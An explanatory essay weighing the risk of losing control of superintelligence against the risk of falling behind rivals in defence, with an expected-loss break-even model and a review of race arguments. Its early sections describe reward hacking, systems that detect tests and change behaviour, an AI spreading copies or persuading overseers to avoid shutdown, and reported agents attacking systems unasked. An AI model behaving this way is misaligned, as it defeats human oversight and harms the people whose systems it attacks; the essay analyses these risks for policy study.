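# Racing to Superintelligence and Falling Behind in Defensive Technology: How to Weigh the Two Risks

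## The two dangers and the choice between them

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. It remains theoretical, but the leading AI companies are already developing models that help build their successors. Building superintelligence in a hurry raises the chance that people will lose control of it, while a state or company that takes its time may face attackers or rivals whose capabilities it cannot counter. Going slower reduces the risk of losing control but, on most accounts, increases the risk of falling behind, so governments and developers have to decide how fast to go.

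### Superintelligence and loss of control

Writers on the subject usually expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come before ASI. AGI means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a skilled human. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that ASI could then be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. Nobody knows when either will arrive, but in a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected dates have quickly moved earlier since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

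The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" more broadly than researchers do. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order making it the federal government's preferred term for AI in general (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The same day, six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes as a one-page pact on industry self-regulation. A federal document with the term in its title may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot.

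Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A system that can write code and run experiments helps engineers build its successor, which does the same work better, so the next system arrives sooner. Better software can also speed up chip design and manufacture, and visible progress attracts more investment in both. If the gains keep reinforcing one another, the result is what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy. However, the early part of the loop has begun. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability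 to build the next generation.

Such speed would matter less if developers could rely on AI systems to do what developers want. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers may specify a goal badly and get what they asked for instead of what they meant. Reinforcement learning, a central training method, rewards a system for good results, but the reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour during training. Because developers can't tell which one a system has learned, a system that behaved well in training may behave very differently in use. Testing may not reveal these problems, because the most advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes adapt their behaviour to it.

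A superintelligence could harm people without malice or consciousness. The harm could be a by-product, for instance of consuming resources that people need. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose anthill will be flooded by a hydroelectric project, even though the engineer in charge has nothing against them.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned system. A system with almost any aim has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would fail at that aim if they did. A superintelligent system could prevent this by spreading copies of itself through the internet or persuading the people in charge to leave it running. Rendall and his co-authors conclude that the only chance to stop such a system would come before it reached superintelligence. People still dispute how likely this sequence is, though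 in the summer of 2026 agents built by OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

### Three ways to fall behind in defence

Defensive technology, such as software patches, vaccines or missile defence, prevents or limits harm from attacks. A defensive lag is the period when an opponent has a dangerous capability that the defender cannot counter. Rapid AI progress could make even a short lag dangerous. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think continued scaling would probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, a six-month lag would span as much progress as five years did before.

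People speak of "falling behind" in three situations that have little in common except the phrase.

In debates on national security, falling behind usually means lagging behind a rival state in military capability. Some analysts worry that a rival's AI could learn to locate a country's missile submarines, which hide at sea so that no first strike can destroy the whole nuclear arsenal. They also worry about a missile defence that nothing could penetrate. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat both, and that even ASI would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Whether or not he is right, the threatened country needs its own military research or an arms-control agreement with the rival. Its security depends on its position relative to that rival, so being ahead has obvious value.

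A society can also lag behind criminals and terrorists who use AI. Suppose an extortion gang uses an AI model to find a flaw in software that hospitals run. The hospitals need a patch before the gang strikes, and the model's developer needs safeguards that make the model refuse such work. A six-month lead over China does not by itself protect the hospitals. The gang may well be using a model from the leading country, in which case faster progress there also gives the gang better tools. The hospitals' safety depends on who gets the stronger models first and on how quickly the software's maintainers fix the flaws the models find.

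The remaining case is humanity's lack of protection against a misaligned AI that someone else has built. Amodei, for example, fears that a swarm of AI agents, as misaligned as those of summer 2026 but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In September he thought this possible within six to twelve months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Missile defence would not help, and hospitals that had patched last month's flaws might still be exposed to new ones. The most direct remedy is for whoever builds the swarm to align it better and have outsiders inspect it before anything goes wrong.

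Countries can help make foreign AI development safer by sharing what they know. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing an American alignment method with China could reduce danger in a similar way. A government that thinks only of its military position will be inclined towards secrecy, and if that secrecy extends to safety research, foreign developers become more likely to make a mistake that harms everyone. A policy of "strengthening defence" can therefore narrow a military gap while widening a gap in safety knowledge.

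### Why the dangers pull in opposite directions

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to get there before a rival. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The problem, Rendall and colleagues argue, is that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. A race shortens the time for alignment work and draws money away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes the competing countries less able to cooperate on safety research.

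Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. But a rival that has not slowed may catch up or pull ahead in that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He also expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defence against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A country that stopped would have to do without the next generation of those tools.

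The danger of reaching superintelligence second depends on whether the first to reach it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. If so, a rival that arrived months later could be dominated permanently. Some analysts doubt this because spies could steal the winner's methods, allowing the loser to catch up soon. If they are right, caution would be less risky than it seems.

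The risk of being cautious also depends on how large a lead a developer or country has. That lead is commonly measured in time or in compute, the computing power available to train, study and run AI models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts the American lead over China at a few months of research and development, and at about nine to one in compute. The lead in months suggests that the United States has almost no time to give up for safety, but the compute figure suggests that it could slow its research and still have resources in reserve if China came close.

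Slowing down can mean pacing or a moratorium. Pacing means deliberately running frontier AI research, the work on the most advanced models, below its maximum speed while development and deployment continue. One way to do this would be to cap the compute that companies use for research. A moratorium is an agreed or self-imposed halt to the development of superintelligence. An international moratorium depends heavily on verification, so each side must be able to check what the other is doing and accept being monitored itself. An argument against a moratorium does not necessarily apply to pacing, because under pacing companies keep releasing and selling new models.

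Companies face the same pressure as states. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI's leading figures that the pace of development may soon require a slowdown, and a belief that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back. This is why more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, in a petition Axios reported in July, asked Washington to back an international framework rather than simply asking their employers to slow down.

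Reducing one danger conflicts most with reducing the other when the feared opponent is a rival state. If the opponents are criminals, faster progress in frontier AI strengthens both attackers and defenders, and the net effect is hard to predict. If the threat is another developer's misaligned AI, speed helps only a developer who can keep its own systems under control. Otherwise, its hurried project adds a second source of the same danger.

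### Who bears the harm

Losing control of a superintelligence harms everyone, whoever caused it. A superintelligence that escaped an American laboratory would endanger people in China and Kenya as much as people in California, including those whose governments had urged caution. Falling behind militarily mainly harms the side that falls behind, and may benefit its rival.

A state cannot prevent a loss of control through its own restraint alone. If several developers can each build superintelligence, the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for all, a problem researchers call the unilateralist's curse. A loss of control in one state would also harm its rivals, which gives them a common interest that they lack in ordinary military competition. Any government that solves the alignment problem therefore has reason to share the solution, even with its enemies.

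The difference in who suffers can also lead a government to a choice that humanity as a whole would reject. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. The gamble may look reasonable to an official who thinks defeat would end everything worth protecting. But a citizen of a third country, who might live tolerably under either superpower's dominance, shares the risk and gains little if the gamble succeeds. The risk also grows with the number of projects. If two projects each carried an independent 10 per cent risk of losing control, the chance of at least one doing so would be 19 per cent.

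The contrast is strongest between loss of control and a military lag that ends in one country's defeat, and weaker for other kinds of lag. Even such a defeat might be permanent, since superintelligence could give a dictatorship the means to keep power indefinitely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to compete fiercely for the lead, had this fear. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage also has a motive to attack before that happens, and a nuclear war would also harm countries outside the conflict. An engineered virus that terrorists released in one country would spread to others, and a lack of protection against a misaligned AI endangers all of humanity from the outset.

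The choice became a public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, called for slower AI development and the heads of OpenAI and xAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, backed him the same day (Murphy, 2026). Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cited the risk of losing ground to competitors, chiefly China. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the call for a slowdown to American companies' wish to keep their market dominance.

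## A simple model of the trade-off

Losing control of superintelligence and losing to a rival differ in both likelihood and harm, so a government cannot decide how fast to move just by asking which is more likely. One standard way to compare them is by expected loss, which multiplies the harm of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. In the simplest version, one state chooses once between "fast" and "slow". This leaves out a great deal, but it helps show which disagreements change the answer.

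### The break-even ratio

Let m be the chance that people lose control of a superintelligence anywhere in the world, whether it comes from the state's own laboratories or a rival's. Let g be the chance that a defensive lag ends in serious defeat for the state, given that people keep control. C is the loss if control goes and K is the loss from defeat, both relative to a future in which neither happens. Then:

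Expected loss = mC + (1 − m)gK

The factor (1 − m) prevents double counting. If a rival defeats the state and then loses control of its own AI, the model counts C and does not add K. The risk from lacking protection against misaligned AI built by others belongs in m, because the resulting harm is loss of control. Only the risk of defeat by people, such as a rival army, belongs in g.

Each speed has its own m and g. Slow has the smaller expected loss when:

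m_slow C + (1 − m_slow)g_slow K < m_fast C + (1 − m_fast)g_fast K

Suppose that slowing does reduce the chance of losing control, so that m_fast − m_slow is positive. Collecting the terms in C on one side and dividing then gives:

C/K > [(1 − m_slow)g_slow − (1 − m_fast)g_fast] / (m_fast − m_slow)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. Slowing down is the better choice only if loss of control is more than that many times as bad as defeat.

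These numbers are invented for illustration. Going fast carries a 15 per cent chance of losing control and, if control holds, a 10 per cent chance of defeat. Going slowly cuts the chance of losing control to 5 per cent but raises the chance of defeat, if control holds, to 30 per cent. The break-even ratio is (0.95 × 0.30 − 0.85 × 0.10) / 0.10, or 2.0, so the state should go slowly if it thinks losing control would be more than twice as bad as defeat. This is true even though going slowly raises the total chance of one of the two disasters from 23.5 to 33.5 per cent.

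Suppose the state can build most of its defences without the fastest models, perhaps by patching software with the AI it already has. Slowing then raises the chance of defeat only to 15 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 0.58. Slowing would be the better choice even if losing control were somewhat less bad than defeat.

If a rival instead keeps racing, the state's restraint may remove little of the danger. In the earlier example of two independent projects, a state that halved its own 10 per cent risk would lower the combined risk only from 19 to 14.5 per cent. If slowing in the first example reduced the chance of losing control from 15 per cent to only 13, the ratio would rise to 8.8.

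### Why changes matter more than levels

The reason for these swings is easier to see if the ratio is written another way:

Break-even ratio = g_fast + (1 − m_slow) × (g_slow − g_fast) / (m_fast − m_slow)

The fraction at the end is the number of percentage points of defeat risk the state takes on by slowing down for each point of loss-of-control risk it removes. In the first example, the state takes on 20 points to remove 10. If the rival keeps racing, the state takes on the same 20 points to remove 2. The overall levels of m and g have much less influence, as the last two rows of the table show.

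| Case | m_fast | m_slow | g_fast | g_slow | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Defences do not need the fastest models | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Rival races on | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 8.8 |
| First example, both m values 30 points higher | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| First example, both g values 30 points higher | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.3 |

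Two officials can therefore disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is and still agree about speed. Suppose one puts the risk of going fast at 45 per cent and the other at 15. If both think that slowing would cut that risk by ten percentage points and that losing control is three times as bad as defeat, both should slow down. The level of risk still limits how much slowing can reduce it. Someone who puts the risk of going fast at 5 per cent cannot expect slowing to remove more than five points, and even if it removed all five, the ratio in the first example would rise to 4.1.

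There are many estimates of the level of risk, and they vary widely. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) uses a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed as its worked example. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate of 25 per cent by 2100 from a group of forecasters and medians of 5 to 10 per cent from surveys of AI researchers.

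Estimates of the change are harder to find. The AI Futures Project suggests that its 75 per cent could fall to around 40 per cent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. It also suggests that the United States could do this while staying ahead of China. With the invented chances of defeat from the first example, those figures give a break-even ratio of about 0.44. If staying ahead of China kept the chance of defeat from rising at all, the ratio would be 0.10. However, the group offers these numbers only "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

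Gan, an economist, builds a mathematical model on the same judgments. In one policy he simulates, a laboratory puts all its compute into safety research for a year and then follows its original development path twelve months late, which leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe. That figure depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which he points out nobody has measured. Extra time also adds risk in his model, because a dangerous system could escape control in any month it is operating. If safety research achieves little, a slower schedule may leave m unchanged or even raise it.

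The change in g is just as open to dispute. If Parrack is right that the American lead in compute leaves room to slow down, slowing barely raises the chance of defeat. If that chance rose only from 10 to 12 per cent, the break-even ratio in the first example would be 0.29.

### If losing control means extinction

Many people who worry about superintelligence think that losing control of it could kill everyone. They may regard that as hundreds or thousands of times worse than defeat by a rival, since most people in a defeated country would survive and might one day recover their freedom. With C that large, almost any reduction in m justifies slowing down. Suppose slowing down lowers the chance of losing control by a tenth of a percentage point, from 15 to 14.9 per cent, and raises the chance of defeat from 10 to 30 per cent. The break-even ratio is about 170, so someone who considers extinction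 a thousand times worse than defeat should still slow down.

For such a person, the choice depends almost entirely on whether slowing lowers m. If m is the same at both speeds, mC drops out of the comparison however large C is, and going fast is better because it carries the smaller chance of defeat. Tan (2025) derives a similar cancellation for two players already in a race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

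If slowing down would raise m, a larger C strengthens the case for speed. Slowing down could raise m by leaving the first superintelligence to a more careless rival, or by leaving a state without the advanced AI it needs to contain someone else's misaligned system.

*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (niplav, 2024) uses a simulation to compare two choices for the United States, racing China to transformative AI and leaving China to build it alone. In the simulation, the average chance of doom was 10 per cent if the United States won the race, 20 per cent if China won it and 15 per cent if the United States stayed out. The two countries were about equally likely to win, so racing also carried an overall risk of about 15 per cent.

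In the model, extinction scored 0, an American-led future 0.95, and a Chinese-led future 0.80 or 0.85, depending on whether there had been a race. Compared with an American-led future, extinction was roughly six to ten times as bad as losing to China. Racing still scored slightly higher than staying out, 0.754 to 0.722, because staying out did not reduce the chance of extinction. The result reversed when niplav assumed that the United States had a 20 per cent chance of persuading China to join an international project with only a 2 per cent risk of extinction. A 10 per cent chance was not quite enough to reverse it.

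### How bad each outcome would be

No measurement can settle the values of C and K, and people who accept the same probabilities can reasonably disagree about them.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) measures catastrophe against the benefit of winning safely, and allows it to be worse than winning is good. Suppose that a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good. It is still worse than losing the race, by a factor that depends on what the loser keeps. If the loser gets nothing, a state that hoped to win is one unit worse off if its rival wins and two units worse off if control is lost, so C/K is 2. If the loser keeps half the value of winning, perhaps because the technology spreads, defeat leaves the state only half a unit worse off and C/K rises to 4.

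*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the benefit of winning in a different break-even calculation, for when a country should refrain from building superintelligence if its rival also refrains. A 10 per cent chance of doom is enough to justify restraint if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 per cent chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. One commenter replied that winning could be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner might gain the resources of the reachable universe. The commenter added that an individual leader who builds superintelligence quickly might live more or less for ever instead of dying of old age.

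The expected-loss formula has no term for benefits that arrive late. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people already alive, most of whom will die without drastic medical progress, and concludes that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting. If future generations also count, C becomes far larger and a few decades of delay matter much less.

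K is no easier to estimate. Someone who expects a victorious dictatorship to last forever, as Aschenbrenner fears, may put K close to C. By contrast, *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* takes a broadly utilitarian view and argues that some common objections to the Chinese Communist Party matter less in the long term than they seem to. K also depends on who is choosing, and it may be close to zero for a citizen of a third country.

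### Assumptions behind the result

The state in the model chooses only once. A real government could slow down now and speed up later if a rival came close, which makes slowing down less of a gamble than the formula implies. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that even if the first AGI is safe, a later, more powerful system might not be. A state that slows down for the first and races to build the second may lose what it gained. A real government also has more than two speeds to choose from. Roussel and colleagues, whose model also has two options and a single round, suspect that under very specific conditions a state would do best to continue development with more attention to safety.

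The model also leaves out any reaction by the rival. In discussion of *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, one reader objected that this kind of expected-value calculation omits the strategic interaction between the two countries. If both would prefer slow development, each country's choice may affect the other's, and a model in which the rival reacts can give a different answer from one with fixed probabilities.

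The probabilities are guesses. Roussel and colleagues also use 15 per cent as the risk of catastrophe from racing. They base it on expert surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. Such a survey gives a rough idea of the risk, but it doesn't measure how much slowing down would change it. When that change is small, small errors in estimating it have a large effect on the ratio. If the rival races on, slowing reduces the chance of losing control to 13 per cent and the ratio is 8.8. If the true figure were 12 per cent, the ratio would be 6.0, and if it were 14 per cent, 17.3. Nobody can estimate these risks to within a percentage point. The race models that Grace (2022) built in connection with *Let's think about slowing down AI* had a similar problem. According to Matuschak's notes on the post,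 the best strategy for avoiding apocalypse was "quite sensitive to many parameters", although many reasonable choices favoured not racing.

A further assumption is that slower AI means weaker defences, which may not be true for some threats. A hospital that takes months to install a patch needs staff and money more than it needs better AI to find the flaw. If AI speed has no effect on the chance of defeat, the break-even ratio drops to g_fast, which is 0.10 in the first example. Faster progress may also help attackers more than defenders. In that case, going slowly reduces both dangers, and if it reduces g far enough, the ratio becomes negative and going slowly is better whatever the values of C and K.

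### How much risk to accept before launching

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, Damon Binder calculates how safe a superintelligence should be before anyone launches it. Gan credits one of his conditions for a worthwhile pause partly to Binder. Binder's model has a single decision-maker whose only aim is for humanity to survive and achieve its potential. In the model, an aligned superintelligence would secure that future and a misaligned one would cause extinction. Until the launch, humanity faces a background risk, which is the yearly chance of catastrophe from other causes such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

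The chance of success is the chance that humanity survives until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the system is then aligned. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second. It is worthwhile as long as the chance of alignment is growing, in proportional terms, faster than the background risk is eating away at survival. Suppose that the launch risk shrinks at a steady yearly rate λ and that the background risk is a constant δ. The best moment to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to:

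δ / (λ + δ)

Binder illustrates this with a launch risk that falls by 10 per cent a year and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which make the acceptable launch risk about 1 per cent. The break-even ratio gives nearly the same figure. Both disasters in Binder's model are extinction, so C/K is 1, and waiting another year is worthwhile only if it removes more launch risk than the 0.1 per cent of background risk it adds. When launch risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting meets this condition only while launch risk is above about 1 per cent.

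The acceptable launch risk depends heavily on the background risk and on how fast safety improves. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, a background risk of 1 per cent a year raises the acceptable launch risk to about 9 per cent, and the background risk would have to be nearly 1.8 per cent a year to justify launching at the 15 per cent used above for going fast. The acceptable launch risk is also about 9 per cent if the background risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year but safety improves by only 1 per cent a year. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, the decision-maker should eventually launch however dangerous the system still is, because waiting for ever means certain extinction.

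Binder's decision-maker acts for all of humanity, while a real government may care most about its own survival. A government that fears nuclear attack faces a higher background risk than humanity as a whole, so it will accept a more dangerous launch. Better safety methods can then backfire. Suppose humanity should wait until the launch risk is 1 per cent, but a frightened government would launch at 9 per cent. A new alignment technique that cuts the risk from 12 per cent to 8 per cent would lead that government to launch at once instead of waiting.

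## The case for staying ahead

Many people in Washington expect AI to determine which country is strongest, and they don't want that country to be China. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge to China would threaten national security.

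The idea already had official backing. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put a Manhattan Project-like programme at the top of its 32 recommendations to Congress, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. The Commission described AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It also called the United States and China "neck and neck", as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. However, it was referring to critical technologies in general, with each country leading in some of them, so the phrase is weak evidence of who was ahead in AGI.

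Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives an early and detailed version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's 2026 policy paper *2028*, which describes two possible outcomes of the contest with China, makes a more guarded case.

### The argument in its holders' terms

Suppose one country is a year or two ahead of another when its AI systems become able to do AI research. The leader's progress then speeds up, while the other country still depends on human researchers. Aschenbrenner imagines that the leader would soon have billions of automated scientists and engineers, smarter than the best humans and working day and night. It would put some of them to work on weapons. He compares the result to going through the military technology of the twentieth century, from horses and trenches to nuclear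 missiles and stealth aircraft, in less than a decade. The other country would be fighting with obsolete equipment.

Aschenbrenner thinks a country that fell behind in AI could not recover as a country behind in missiles could, because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones, and the country with the better systems could pull away for good. The Washington Examiner's *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* expresses the same fear: "Falling behind may mean never catching up." In the nuclear arms race, by contrast, each superpower had thousands of weapons by the 1980s, so a crash programme to build more would not have saved either from retaliation.

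Defeat might also be worse than in the past. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic warns that powerful AI could remove that need. Aschenbrenner thinks a ruler with an obedient robotic army and police force would no longer have to fear coups or uprisings. In the model's terms, people who accept these arguments expect g, the chance of defeat, to rise steeply if their country slows down. They also put K, the loss from defeat, close to C, the loss if control fails. Unless slowing down greatly reduces the chance of losing control, they will regard falling behind as the greater danger.

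### Whether a lead compounds

Anthropic attributes the compounding to compute. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and improve its algorithms more, which lets it get more out of the same compute. Recursive self-improvement would speed up the cycle.

Faster AI progress alone can widen the capability gap between two countries, even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability doubles every year and that one country is six months behind. The leader's systems are then about 1.4 times as capable. If research speeds up until capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lag leaves the leader with systems four times as capable. For the lag to lengthen, the leader needs an advantage that the follower doesn't acquire when it reaches the same stage. A lasting surplus of compute could be such an advantage.

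The follower can also copy the leader, and a better American model gives it better material to copy. Anthropic estimates that Chinese models are only several months behind American ones, despite the large gap in compute. It attributes this partly to talent, but also to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic in February accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

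Aschenbrenner worries more about theft. He thinks someone could pass on the key algorithmic ideas in an hour-long call, and that a spy who stole a finished AI system that could do AI research would let China start its own intelligence explosion. If China were also less cautious, it could overtake the country it had stolen from.

Both therefore want to stop the leaks. Aschenbrenner would lock down the laboratories. Anthropic would promote American AI abroad, tighten export controls and act against distillation. It thinks the last two measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. None of these proposals requires American companies to speed up frontier research. If leads compound but also leak, a government might gain more from protecting its existing lead than from hurrying to the next model.

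Some advocates of speed would make copying easier. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says the race can be won either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. But anyone, including China, can download and modify an open-weight model, so an American company that published its best work would give up the lead it needed to reach superintelligence first.

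The companies making this case have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and published its paper during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, while Congress was debating export controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". These interests are a reason to check the companies' evidence, but they don't make the compounding mechanism false.

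### From better models to military power

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug in and at least equal in numbers to the US-led coalition. The coalition's technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights, was by his estimate 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If superintelligence compresses decades of military research into a few years, he argues, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

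In 1991, however, the coalition had already built its weapons and trained soldiers to use them. A country that is ahead in AI models may have only the designs. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, makes this objection in *The Race to What?* (2026), a reply to Amodei. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination. Before a drone can fight, someone has to find the minerals, make the components and supply the energy, and an army has to transport the drone and learn to use it. One country could have the best model while the other uses AI in more of its factories and vehicles.

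Several people who want the United States to prevail similarly doubt that it should concentrate on building the best model. A 2025 Daily Caller article calls the contest "a fight, where size matters" and argues that America should give up its habit of innovating first. Christian Brose, president of the weapons maker Anduril, told the Hoover Institution that limited industrial capacity had left American munitions stocks thin. Faster AI development alone would not replenish them.

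Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would solve manufacturing as well. Once AI can run robots, factories can build more factories, and he imagines billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But this takes time. He suggests that economies might grow by tens of per cent a year and that the leader's would dwarf the others "within at most a decade". If two countries started level and each grew by 30 per cent a year once it had robot factories, a six-month head start would leave the leader with about 14 per cent more output, and a two-year head start with about 69 per cent more. Those margins are useful, but far smaller than the advantage the US-led coalition had in the Gulf War. The United States and China would not start level either, since Aschenbrenner himself says that China is better at building things. In a decade China added about as much electricity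 capacity as the United States has in total.

The link between AI models and power is much stronger in hacking, because hacking needs no new factories. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack. With its help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Bauschard accepts that the ability to launch cyberattacks that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from would be a serious strategic advantage, but he objects to treating a general lead in AI as if it were that advantage.

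Anthropic partly agrees with him. In its paper, it lists model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability as fronts of the competition, and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by using them more widely. It still considers intelligence the most important front, because better models drive adoption and because a regime could field a new capability in "weeks, not years". That timescale is plausible for software, or for drones already in service that need only an update, but much less plausible for a new kind of submarine or missile defence.

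### Whether a country that falls behind could catch up

A follower that keeps improving will eventually reach the capability the leader has today. For the gap to become permanent, the leader must either keep improving faster than the follower or use its advantage to stop the follower. Aschenbrenner expects that it could do both, but he also gives an example of a follower catching up. Google seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but a year and a half later it was a serious competitor. He uses the example to warn Americans against dismissing China, but it could equally reassure a country that had fallen behind.

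A country may also be safe without catching up fully. In the missile race, the weaker side needed only enough surviving warheads to deter an attack, though whether AI could take away that protection remains disputed. In its paper, Anthropic expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line, rather than a race that a country can lose once and for all. In its worse scenario for 2028, China is only a few months behind the United States, still competing and gaining influence through cheap exports. That would be a serious loss for the United States, but most people would consider it much less bad than conquest, so K should be lower too.

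Catching up also matters less if the rival was never close to taking the lead. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down have misjudged what Beijing can do. The title refers to the belief of many Americans around 1960 that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, when the United States was ahead.

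### Winning, deterring and gaining time

People who want the United States to lead would use that lead in different ways, and they make different assumptions about m, the chance of losing control, and g.

Some want to win the race outright. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, predicts that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win the twenty-first century. This position is easiest to defend if m is small or does not depend on speed, as Trump seems to believe. He blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen", and said that winning would itself help with the risks. He also said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president", as reported by Chitwood (2026) in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*.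 If speed has no effect on m, only g matters. Some military writers want to win without making that assumption. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the race but accepts that existential risks "remain for any winner". Anyone who takes this view has to show that winning reduces g enough to justify whatever hurrying adds to m.

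Others want a lead to deter attack. In the better of Anthropic's scenarios, an overwhelming American advantage discourages aggression. Bauschard also wants democracies to be strong enough to deter attack, but he asks only that they be able to counter what China builds. If that is enough, g stays low through a modest slowdown and rises sharply only when an opponent gains a capability that cannot be countered. Deterrence also requires a low m for the systems a state relies on, because a threat works only if the state can decide whether to carry it out. An overwhelming lead may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI work, if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. Aschenbrenner also expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, at least initially.

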